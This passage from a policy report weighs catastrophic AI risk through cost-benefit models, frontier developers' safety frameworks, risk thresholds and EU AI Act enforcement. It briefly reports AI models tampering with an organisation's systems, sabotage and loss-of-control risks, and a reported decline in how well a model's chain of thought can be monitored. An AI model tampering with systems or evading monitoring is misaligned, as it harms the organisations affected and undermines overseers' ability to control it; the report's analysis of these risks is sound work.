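It is also hard to draw conclusions about AI alone from the calculation. AI safety and governance account for up to $10 billion of about $320 billion in itemised costs, and most of the rest is for preventing pandemics. Shulman and Thornley can support the pandemic measures with past experience, since Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion and pandemics that bad occur about once a century. There is no similar record for AI. Still, the $10 billion would pay for itself if it cut the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by only about 1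 in 65,000.

Unlike many people who worry about extinction, Shulman and Thornley do not rely on the value of all the people who might live in the future. They think that argument could require a government to adopt policies that voters would not support for long, such as cutting pensions and medical care to fund underground colonies, or paying researchers large salaries to give up slightly risky work. About 80% of the years of American life that their package would save belong to people already alive.

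The main calculation also includes only American lives, so it estimates the most the United States should spend alone. On the cautious figures, a measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the global risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States, but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the bill. Each country would then have a reason to wait for others to pay, as Olson's account of collective action predicts.

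### Growth against extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones examined a choice that is closer to the one regulators face over a new model. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), he imagines that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. He asks how large a risk people should accept. In simple terms, the limit is:

largest acceptable risk = 1 − (value of life without AI ÷ value of life with AI)

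If AI made life worth twice as much, people could accept up to a 50% chance of extinction. This limit depends on how much people gain from being richer, and Jones (2025) summarises how it changes.

| Assumption | Largest acceptable risk | Value of life with AI compared with life without it |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being | 33% | 1.5 times |
| Extra income matters much less to people who are already well off | 2% or less | No more than 1.02 times |
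| As in the row above, but AI also halves death rates | About 25% | 1.33 times |

Jones explains the second row by remarking that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television. People who already live well have more to lose from an early death than to gain from more goods. The value of longer life does not fall the way the value of extra goods does, so a cure for cancer and heart disease could justify a large risk of extinction. On this reasoning, only a person's total risk of death matters, whether it comes from cancer or AI.

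That last step leaves out the people who would never be born and treats the death of everyone at once as no worse than the same number of separate deaths. It also assumes that people have to choose between dangerous AI and no medical progress. If a slower or more limited system could find the same cures, the large risk would be unnecessary.

The calculation assumes one average person who both benefits from the growth and bears the risk. But the owners of AI companies may get much of the growth while everyone shares the risk, so a level of risk that suits the average person could be too high for most people. Jones wonders whether entrepreneurs are less averse to risk than others. If so, they would choose a level of risk closer to the one in the first row, and the public would bear it too.

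### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones (2025) assumes that companies will develop AI anyway and asks how much society should spend on making it safer. He starts with a rough calculation. If a life is worth $10 million, an American should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. That is more than yearly US output per person, which is about $85,000. Spread over one or two decades, it comes to 5% to 10% of income a year, before allowing for the possibility that the spending won't work very well.

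His formula includes that allowance:

share of income spent on safety ÷ share left for consumption = effect of spending × risk × value of life

Jones suggests that a 1% rise in spending reduces the risk by at least 0.01%, a ratio of 0.01. He takes the risk to be 1% and values the rest of an average American's life at 180 times a year's consumption. Multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so spending about 1.8% of national income would be justified.

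The full model gives a much higher figure because the effect of spending changes with the amount spent. In the main case, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's national income would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of national income every year for the decade, or about $13,400 per American a year, which would lower the risk to 0.67%.

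| Change to the main case | Best share of national income per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A full year's income removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people also count, as a group as large as today's population | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different combinations of assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of national income. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs, but zero in a third of them.

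Those runs combine a low risk with spending that achieves little. Jones notes that if the risk in the main case were 0.1% instead of 1%, the best amount to spend would be zero. This does not fit well with his remark to Stanford GSB (2026), his university's business school, that people should want to act because the risk is "there and not zero". In his model, a real risk can be too small to justify any spending if money reduces it slowly enough.

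Nobody knows how well AI safety spending works, so Jones drew its effectiveness at random from almost the whole range between useless and nearly perfect. His 8.1% average therefore reflects his choice of range. He also compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of national income in the face of a 0.3% risk of death, though he admits that this was not necessarily the right amount. People could see that staying at home reduced infections, but it is unclear what $13,400 per person a year would buy in AI safety.

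The paper is more convincing as an argument against spending almost nothing. The first few billion probably reduce the risk more per dollar than the next trillion, so governments could start well below the model's figure and learn what works. Jones also asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

### When it is better to adopt slowly

Governments can also influence how quickly people adopt AI. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new, faster-growing one. Nobody knows at first whether the new technology will have many harmful uses, an outcome Acemoglu and Lensman call a disaster. If a disaster occurs, some industries that have adopted the technology will be unable to switch back. For example, schools might be unable to stop using language models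 even after learning that they harm education.

Each year without a disaster makes a later one seem less likely. Suppose people initially think there is a 50% chance that the technology is disastrous, and that if it is, this would come to light at a rate of 10% per year. After ten years without trouble, their estimate falls to 27%, and after twenty years to 12%.

An industry should switch when the extra output in a year exceeds the expected loss from being caught by a disaster in that year:

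extra output > chance of a disaster × chance of being unable to switch back × total loss

Suppose an industry produces €100 million a year with the old technology, which is not improving, and €110 million with AI. After a disaster, AI would cause €150 million of damage a year, and both its output and the damage would keep growing. The discount rate and the chance of a disaster in the current year are both 5%.

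| Chance of being unable to switch back | Growth of the new technology | Expected loss | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% a year | €75 million | Wait |
| 5% | 1% a year | €7.5 million | Switch |
| 5% | 4% a year | €15 million | Wait |

The gain from switching is €10 million in every row. In the last row, waiting is better because the technology grows faster. Faster growth favors waiting in the model because a more powerful technology also does more damage when people misuse it, and because a short delay gives up little when most of the gains lie far in the future. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore conclude that society should usually adopt such a technology gradually and speed up once it is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

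Private companies in the model adopt the technology too quickly if they pay for only part of the damage it causes. They may also adopt it in the wrong industries. For example, a social media platform could profit from AI-generated disinformation that could be disastrous for democracy. A separate tax for each industry could correct this. If that is impractical, a government can improve matters by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk is low enough.

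The case for waiting depends on two assumptions. The first is that adoption is hard to undo, since an industry that could always switch back would lose little by trying the technology. The second is that people learn about the danger at the same speed however few industries use it. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the second assumption by arguing that people can recognise many kinds of misuse before a technology is widespread. That may be true of cyberattacks, which a few users are enough to reveal, but it is less plausible for mass unemployment or a gradual loss of trust in elections, which might appear only after almost everyone has adopted AI. For such harms, waiting would teach society less, although it would still postpone the damage.

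### Losses with no upper limit

All these calculations assume a single size of disaster or cap the loss. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in a 2009 paper on climate change that this can hide the most important part of the problem. Disasters vary in size, and if very large ones are not rare enough, they account for most of the expected loss. Statisticians call a distribution with this property fat-tailed.

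The table starts with the €5 trillion disaster and adds larger ones. A disaster ten times larger is twenty times less likely in the middle column, but only five times less likely in the last column.

| Cost of the disaster | Expected yearly loss, thin tail | Expected yearly loss, fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| €5 trillion | €500 million | €500 million |
| €50 trillion | €250 million | €1 billion |
| €500 trillion | €125 million | €2 billion |
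| €5,000 trillion | €63 million | €4 billion |

The middle column never totals more than €1 billion, however many rows the analyst adds. The total of the last column has no upper limit, so the analyst could justify any precaution by adding enough rows.

Weitzman found that limited data can produce a fat tail even when the underlying risk is modest, because a few observations cannot rule out extreme values. He also assumed that people's well-being falls without limit as their consumption approaches zero. Under those conditions, the expected loss is infinite, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis no longer works.

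William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the result holds only under special conditions. The simplest objection is that humanity can't lose more than everything it has, so the loss has a limit. Weitzman accepted that a limit would make the estimate finite, but pointed out that the estimate would then depend heavily on where the analyst set the limit.

An AI catastrophe could, at most, kill everyone. The value of a statistical life applies only to small risks, so it has little meaning as a way to price that outcome. At the American figure of $13.7 million per life, 8 billion deaths would cost about $110,000 trillion, roughly a thousand times what the world produces in a year. Only people who were already rich could pay $13.7 million to avoid certain death. Shulman and Thornley's calculation is sounder because it prices a reduction of about 1 in 1,800 in each person's risk.

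### Can a tiny probability justify anything?

With a loss that large, the invented model would fail if its yearly chance of causing human extinction were above about 1 in 370 million. No test could show that a model's risk is lower than that. By the same arithmetic, a one-in-a-billion yearly chance that the CERN collider destroys the Earth would have an expected cost of $110 million a year. Critics of expected-value reasoning worry, as the German court did, that anyone could stop a useful project this way.

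One answer to the general objection to tiny probabilities is that the best-known estimates for AI are not tiny. Even the superforecasters' figure is about 1 in 260 by the end of the century. The running example's 1 in 10,000 chance each year adds up to about 1 in 200 over fifty years, and people insure themselves against less likely events. Anyone who wants to dismiss the risk therefore has to argue that these estimates are wrong.

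This answer works for AI as a whole but less well for one model or one safety rule, whose effect on the risk may really be tiny. In *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) proposed that American agencies still calculate the numbers, but also explain their decision in words whenever it depends on a very small probability of a very large loss. He drafted an amendment to Circular A-4 to that effect, and principles under which agencies would not ignore a risk just because its probability falls below an arbitrary threshold.

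A written explanation can expose a weak argument. If the analyst can't describe how a model would cause the disaster, or why a ban would prevent it, the size of the potential loss should not make up for the missing explanation. The analyst should also count any disasters that a banned model might have helped prevent, as Sunstein's objection to strong precaution implies.

### Disasters nobody has thought of

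Some economists reject numerical estimates. Phillips-Robins quotes John Kay and Mervyn King, who believe people can discuss catastrophes such as nuclear annihilation "only in terms of stories". He replies, following Milton Friedman, that people who refuse to name a probability still act as if they had one. For example, someone who takes the New York subway must think an attack that day is very unlikely.

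A government that uses cost-benefit analysis and allows the invented model is likewise acting as if the chance of the disaster were below 6 in 100,000, whether or not it has an estimate. It can't avoid taking a position, but that position may not be well founded, and a number somebody made up to complete a calculation can look more reliable than it is.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder problem, which is that an analyst can give a probability only to an event that somebody has thought of. When a company tests a new drug, doctors already know what liver damage looks like and only need to find out how often the drug causes it. But nobody has a complete list of what could go wrong with the most capable AI models. People also tend to assume that the worst future event will resemble the worst past one, which the paper calls the Lucretius problem.

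One proposal for estimating the cost of AI disasters borrows a method from terrorism insurance. The US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. A 2024 exercise described a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and specified the amount of explosive and the wind direction. For AI, one team would write equally detailed scenarios, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate the likelihood and cost of each. The two groups would repeat the exercise regularly, so that more of the possible disasters have at least a rough cost estimate.

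Carpenter and colleagues expect this to reduce exaggerated fears as well as complacency, because a vague threat may look much less likely once somebody has to explain every step. But detail can also make a threat seem more likely. In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people often judge a detailed story more probable than a general one that includes it, even though it cannot be. Keeping the writers and underwriters apart would prevent the writers from defending their own scenarios, but vivid details could still lead the underwriters to overestimate the risk.

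The method can't show how much is missing from the list. If the known scenarios add up to an expected loss of €200 million a year, the hypothetical model passes by €100 million, but a single overlooked scenario could make it fail. Overlooked benefits could then make it pass again, and underwriters aren't estimating those either.

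## How frontier developers decide that a risk is acceptable

The company that builds a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) is usually the first to weigh the model's risks. It has the best access to the evidence because it can test the model before anyone else sees it, but it also has the strongest reason to find the risk acceptable because it earns money from releasing the model.

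The largest developers have published safety frameworks that describe how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds above which they would treat a severe risk as intolerable. Some frameworks now have a legal role too. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to meet California's law on frontier AI and the EU's Code of Practice, but the company still assesses the risks itself.

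### From a list of risks to a release

A developer starts by choosing which risks to track. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists four: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in losses. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concentrates on larger disasters, such as threats to human existence. It covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and AI that automates research.

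This choice already leaves out most diffuse harms. In the worked example, the €3 losses add up to €300 million a year, but no single incident causes them, so they would probably never enter the assessment. Anthropic deals with other harms through separate policies. OpenAI's list includes one societal harm, since manipulation covers election interference. But OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and thinks monitoring after release often works better than testing beforehand. The danger to elections therefore has little influence on whether OpenAI releases a model.

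Staff then test the model's abilities. OpenAI sorts these abilities into tiers. A model reaches the top tier for cyberattacks if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI assumes a model can do at least as much as its test results show, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold only because it could not rule out that the model had done so.

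The company next adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers, limits on who can use certain functions, monitoring for misuse, and security to stop thieves from copying the model. It must then decide whether to accept the risk that remains, called the residual risk.

In the worked example, the disaster has an expected cost of €500 million a year, and the model's other effects are worth a net €300 million. The model would break even if safeguards prevented 40% of the expected damage. If they prevented 90%, the expected cost would fall to €50 million and the model would pass by €250 million. But if those safeguards worked only half the time, the expected cost would be €275 million and the margin would shrink to €25 million.

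In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had been off for 11 months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Anthropic downgraded a verdict it had published in February, which had assumed better protection than the company was providing. The extra risk may have been small, because contractors are a less likely source of attacks than the general public.

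Finally, the company decides and publishes its reasons. OpenAI releases a document called a system card with each major model. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its released models and some that only its staff use. It can remove sensitive passages from the public version, but must show the full text to at least 200 employees.

### How the companies' rules differ

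Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI has two frameworks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal duties, and the older Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach. OpenAI last rewrote the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that a new version was on the way, but OpenAI was still using the April 2025 version to judge models in September.

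| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Do benefits enter the decision? | Yes, the company must explain whether they justify the risks | The rule for accepting residual risk does not mention them |
| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and in some cases also the board and a trust | The company's leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group |
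| Is any risk ruled out whatever the benefit? | Only in certain competitive situations | Yes, any residual risk above an "acceptable" level, which has no fixed number |
| Can a rival's conduct loosen the rule? | Yes | Yes, under conditions |

Anthropic's policy is to aim for models whose benefits to the world exceed their costs, but it gives no method for measuring either. Two executives make the final decision. If the decision depends heavily on a comparison with rivals' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who choose some of the board's members, must also approve it.

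In such a case, Anthropic must also describe the benefits of advancing its models, including its ability to contribute to safety research and policy. This lets the company count its leading position in the industry as a public benefit. The argument may be right, since a laboratory with no advanced models would find it harder to study them. But it could be used to justify almost any release, as could the appeal to European leadership that Meta made in Cologne.

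OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* looks stricter, because it allows no extra risk for a very useful model. If the residual risk is too high, OpenAI does not release the model until further safeguards reduce it. The framework uses two capability levels, High and Critical. Safeguards must "sufficiently" minimise the risk before a High model is released, and also during development for a Critical model.

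The decision depends on what counts as sufficient. Under an earlier version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could release only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards, on a scale it had defined in advance. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that the later version "isn't much of a commitment". A company could still weigh benefits informally when deciding how much risk is acceptable, without the public seeing it.

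OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Google DeepMind and Meta used similar ideas in the frameworks they published in February 2025. Google DeepMind left the decision to an internal governance body and warned that it might not adopt all its own measures unless others did the same. Meta said it would stop developing a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe if it could not reduce the risk. This limit was firm, but the word "uniquely" made a model less likely to reach it if other tools could do the same damage.

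### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's earlier policy was stricter than its present one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless the company's precautions kept the risk below an acceptable level. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy required the company to pause if it could not put the necessary protections in place in time, regardless of what its rivals did.

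On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this promise with separate lists of what it would do alone and what it thought the whole industry should do. It argued that the danger to society depends on all developers. If a careful company stopped while others carried on, it would lose its ability to do safety research, and the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

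The new policy still requires a delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines mainly by their ability to automate AI research:

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If all competitors with such models have strong protections, Anthropic must delay until its own are at least as good.

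Neither applies if several companies are closely matched and one is careless. This is the most dangerous kind of race, and the one for which Anthropic has promised the least. The company can still pause, and says it would strongly consider doing so.

Reasonable arguments support the change. A unilateral pause could achieve little if customers and researchers moved to a less careful rival. A promise that a company expects to break under pressure may also be worse than an honest statement of what it will do. The new policy at least obliges Anthropic to admit when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it thinks they add little to the danger from other developers.

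But every developer can make the same argument. If each one continues because it expects the others to continue, they may all take risks that none of them would take alone. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung warned of this result in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), before Anthropic changed its policy. Critics also doubt that Anthropic is the careful company its argument assumes. In November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called it "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the February decision among their reasons.

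Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the wider debate in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He maintained that stopping AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because the benefits were great. He also thought that developers could make the risks very small through the right choices, and that the industry should slow down enough to do so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts this optimistic view more than he argues for it.

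Anthropic postponed the start of the main training run for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. These steps show that a developer can hold back without a binding promise. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026), so investors did not treat a short delay as a disaster. But that was only one day's reaction, and a longer pause could cost much more. Anthropic's executives can also end a voluntary pause whenever they choose.

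### How small increases in risk add up

Anthropic's reasoning relies on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of existing models and tools. If a criminal can get the same instructions from a search engine or a rival's model, withholding a new model prevents little harm. Cost-benefit analysts make the same comparison when they measure a policy's effects against a baseline.

A problem arises when each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose the hypothetical model has a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing the €5 trillion disaster, and each new release replaces the previous model and raises that chance by 10%.

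| Model | Increase over the previous model | Increase over the starting model | Expected yearly cost of the disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | None | €500 million |
| 1st release | 10% | 10% | €550 million |
| 5th release | 10% | 61% | €805 million |
| 10th release | 10% | 159% | €1,297 million |

If each release raises the risk by 10%, the risk after ten releases is about 2.6 times (1.1¹⁰) as high as at the start, even though each reviewer saw an increase of only 10%.

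Measuring the increase in risk makes sense if it is compared with the extra benefit from the same release. If every release brought extra benefits worth more than the risk it added, society would be better off after all ten. The mistake is to compare the increase with the model's entire benefit. Suppose the starting model's other effects are worth €300 million a year, and each release raises that by €20 million. The first release adds €50 million to the expected cost of the disaster and the tenth adds €118 million. Both increases look small next to a total benefit of over €300 million, but each is larger than the €20 million of benefit that the release adds. By the tenth release, society's expected balance has fallen from −€200 million to −€797 million a year.

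Koessler and colleagues think marginal risk is usually the right measure for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, but not for dangers that would not exist without it, such as an AI system escaping human control. They add that a company should state the increase in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

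They also point out that nobody has settled whether the baseline should be a world without current AI systems, one with only rivals' systems, or one that includes the company's own earlier models. Using a fixed date keeps the baseline from rising over time. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic similarly gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline in its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

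Anthropic uses a moving baseline when it justifies a release by marginal risk, because it compares its models with the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic and a competitor may each treat the other's model as unavoidable, even though they could avoid both risks if both held back. Anthropic's board and trust must approve such decisions, which provides some protection, but both belong to the company and cannot control its rivals.

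### Three ways to set a limit

A company could avoid gradual increases by setting a limit on total risk. Koessler and colleagues call this a risk threshold and distinguish it from a capability threshold, which describes what a model can do, such as help a novice make a known biological weapon. A risk threshold would limit the probability of an attack of a given size. American aviation has a risk threshold for failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely, which should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

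Koessler and colleagues found three main ways in which regulators set a numerical limit on acceptable risk. One is to look at risks people already accept, such as the risk of driving. This works poorly for AI, since many of the people at risk may never use the model.

The most common way to set a risk limit is to copy one from another industry or country. Many regulators allow the same yearly risk of death to an individual, one in a million, but they agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. A developer free to choose which industry to copy could therefore make its limit up to 100,000 times looser.

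The remaining method is cost-benefit analysis, which few regulators have used systematically. Maritime regulators are an exception. They set how much benefit society should receive for each death shipping causes by using the ratio from aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record. They measured benefit by companies' revenue.

To take an example with invented numbers, if aviation earned €2 billion for each death, an AI developer with €10 billion in yearly revenue would be allowed to cause five expected deaths a year. If it doubled its prices without losing customers, it would be allowed to cause ten, even though its model was no more useful. A developer that gave away an equally useful model would have no revenue, so it would not be allowed to cause any.

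Koessler and colleagues' main objection is that revenue may leave out many of AI's benefits to society, such as fundamental scientific advances. Revenue can also be larger than those benefits. If a translator's customers switch to an AI model, their payments add to the developer's revenue, but the translator's lost income is not subtracted. And because revenue is the part of the benefit that goes to the company, a limit based on it allows more risk as the company earns more.

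Whichever method they choose, regulators must also decide how much companies should spend to reduce risks and how cautious to be when the evidence is uncertain. Some are especially strict about large accidents. In the Dutch nuclear industry, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely, whereas a cost-benefit analyst who counted only expected deaths would require it to be only ten times less likely.

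Koessler and colleagues think companies should not yet follow risk thresholds mechanically, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable and a company could adjust them to get the answer it wants. They recommend using risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, which are easier to test. Ideally, regulators would set the acceptable level of risk, since they have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies.

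Developers have adopted only part of this advice. OpenAI's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion define a minimum severity of harm, and the company estimates probabilities for most of the risks it tracks. But its rule for accepting residual risk sets no maximum probability. Anthropic sets no number either. It says developers should make a "strong argument" that the risk is low, and it considers AI too unpredictable to specify detailed criteria in advance.

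Such an argument is close to a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case can include a numerical risk limit. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an illustrative limit under which a system would be unacceptable if it had a one in 10 million or greater chance per year of causing at least 1,000 deaths. If the disaster in the worked example killed that many people, the invented model's risk would be a thousand times the limit, however much the model earned. But a strict version of this rule, like a literal duty to prove safety, might stop all frontier models.

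### OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, the highest level of danger in its framework. OpenAI was also dealing with a separate security incident, in which one of its model evaluations had affected Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* set out plans for better security, alignment research and monitoring. Constantin put the extra computing needed for the new monitoring at about 20%.

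By 1 September, more testing had convinced the company that Astra did meet the threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In tests led by experts, it found flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system and built working attacks, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model needed stronger safeguards for both development and release. It published the system card two days later and released the model that month.

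OpenAI weighed Astra's hacking ability against the defences in place. It examined whether people could bypass the safeguards to carry out attacks, whether the model behaved as intended, and whether staff could monitor it. Astra's Critical rating therefore made the release more expensive but did not stop it.

OpenAI planned to expand its monitoring of the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. But InfoQ notes that the system card reported a substantial decline in how well this reasoning can be monitored, so the monitoring gives less protection than the plan alone would suggest. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the result, though its rules do not specify how large a decline would block a release.

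OpenAI's test left out several other effects:

- **Benefits to defenders.** OpenAI recognised that models like Astra can strengthen computer security as well as threaten it, but its rule for accepting risk gives this no weight.
- **Small frauds.** A pensioner who loses her savings to an AI-written email is not part of an incident that costs $1 billion, even if thousands of people suffer the same loss separately.
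- **The cost to other companies.** If models find flaws faster, software makers have to repair them faster, whether or not they use AI themselves.
- **The distribution of gains and losses.** The rule does not distinguish between a risk that falls on paying customers and one that falls on people who get nothing from the model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers some everyday harms, with chapters on health advice and false statements, and tests of how the model treats users under 18. These are separate from the chapter on preparedness for severe harm, and the preparedness rule does not combine everyday and severe harms into one total. A model could therefore do well on catastrophic risk while causing many small harms.

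### Outside review of Anthropic's verdict

On advice from their own staff, OpenAI's leaders decided that Astra's safeguards were good enough. Anthropic has let outsiders check part of one of its verdicts. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered Claude Mythos 5 and a more capable model it was using internally. After several security incidents, Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for the risk that models tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026).

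METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's risk report, with access to a private version and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

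Where such thresholds are set matters because Anthropic's strictest duties depend on them. Unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for an outside review, the company must obtain one only if a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a model that the company thinks has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. The same judgement determines whether the promises to delay can apply. Anthropic revised that threshold on 8 July, explaining that the old wording was unclear about what to do if AI sped up research while overall progress stayed steady. The explanation is plausible, since the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. But the company still defines the threshold, judges whether a model has crossed it, and bears the burden of the stricter duties if one has.

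METR's review reduces this problem but does not remove it. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the published review, although METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. The review came out on 5 November, almost four months after the date it assessed, so METR could correct the public record only after Anthropic's staff had been using the models for months.

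## How regulators and courts review frontier risk decisions

METR could disagree with Anthropic about a threshold but could not overrule the company. The European Commission, by contrast, can order a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market. California and New York have passed frontier AI laws that mainly require developers to disclose how they judge risk. In November 2026, four nonprofits asked a California court to order five developers to stop building more capable models.

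### Systemic risk in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely through the products other companies build on them. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of their actual or foreseeable effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

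Widespread harm can therefore count because of a model's reach, and damage to elections can count as an effect on society even if no individual can show a loss. But a flaw that every cheap model shares would fall outside the definition, because the risk has to come from advanced capabilities. Whether the €3 losses in the worked example qualify depends on what causes them.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model is advanced enough to pose systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of computing work. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Act requires providers of these models to assess and mitigate those risks but is vague about what this involves.

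The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) supplies much of the missing detail for general-purpose AI (GPAI). The independent experts who led the drafting describe it as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act (*AI Act Documents*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. Meta refused, so it must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

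### The Code's test for an acceptable risk

Companies that sign the Code promise to decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable before they go ahead with developing, selling or using it. They must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to fundamental rights.

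For each of the four dangers, the company defines risk tiers based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The company explains how it will use the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, then reassess the risk.

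Under the commitment as worded on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories specify the criteria and decide whether their models meet them. The Code requires a safety margin but sets no figure for it. The margin must be appropriate to the risk and allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after testing, that the tests miss some of its abilities, or that people get round the safeguards.

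Suppose the developer in the worked example will accept an expected disaster cost of up to €100 million a year. Safeguards that cut the cost from €500 million to €50 million would meet that limit, but the cost would exceed it if they worked only half the time. A developer that took the safety margin seriously would have to allow for that possibility, but developers could reasonably disagree about how much.

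In the acceptance step, the company compares the risk with its criteria and does not have to weigh the risk against the model's benefits. This is closer to OpenAI's rule for residual risk than to Anthropic's policy of explaining whether benefits justify risks. A company could still let a model's commercial value influence where it sets its tiers.

One limit on this freedom is the Code's statement that appropriate measures will often require "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A company that develops better safeguards can therefore raise the standard for everyone else, whereas under the companies' own frameworks a careless rival can be a reason to relax the rules.

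### What the Commission can do

The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the Commission's powers. The Commission can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or order the company to withdraw it.

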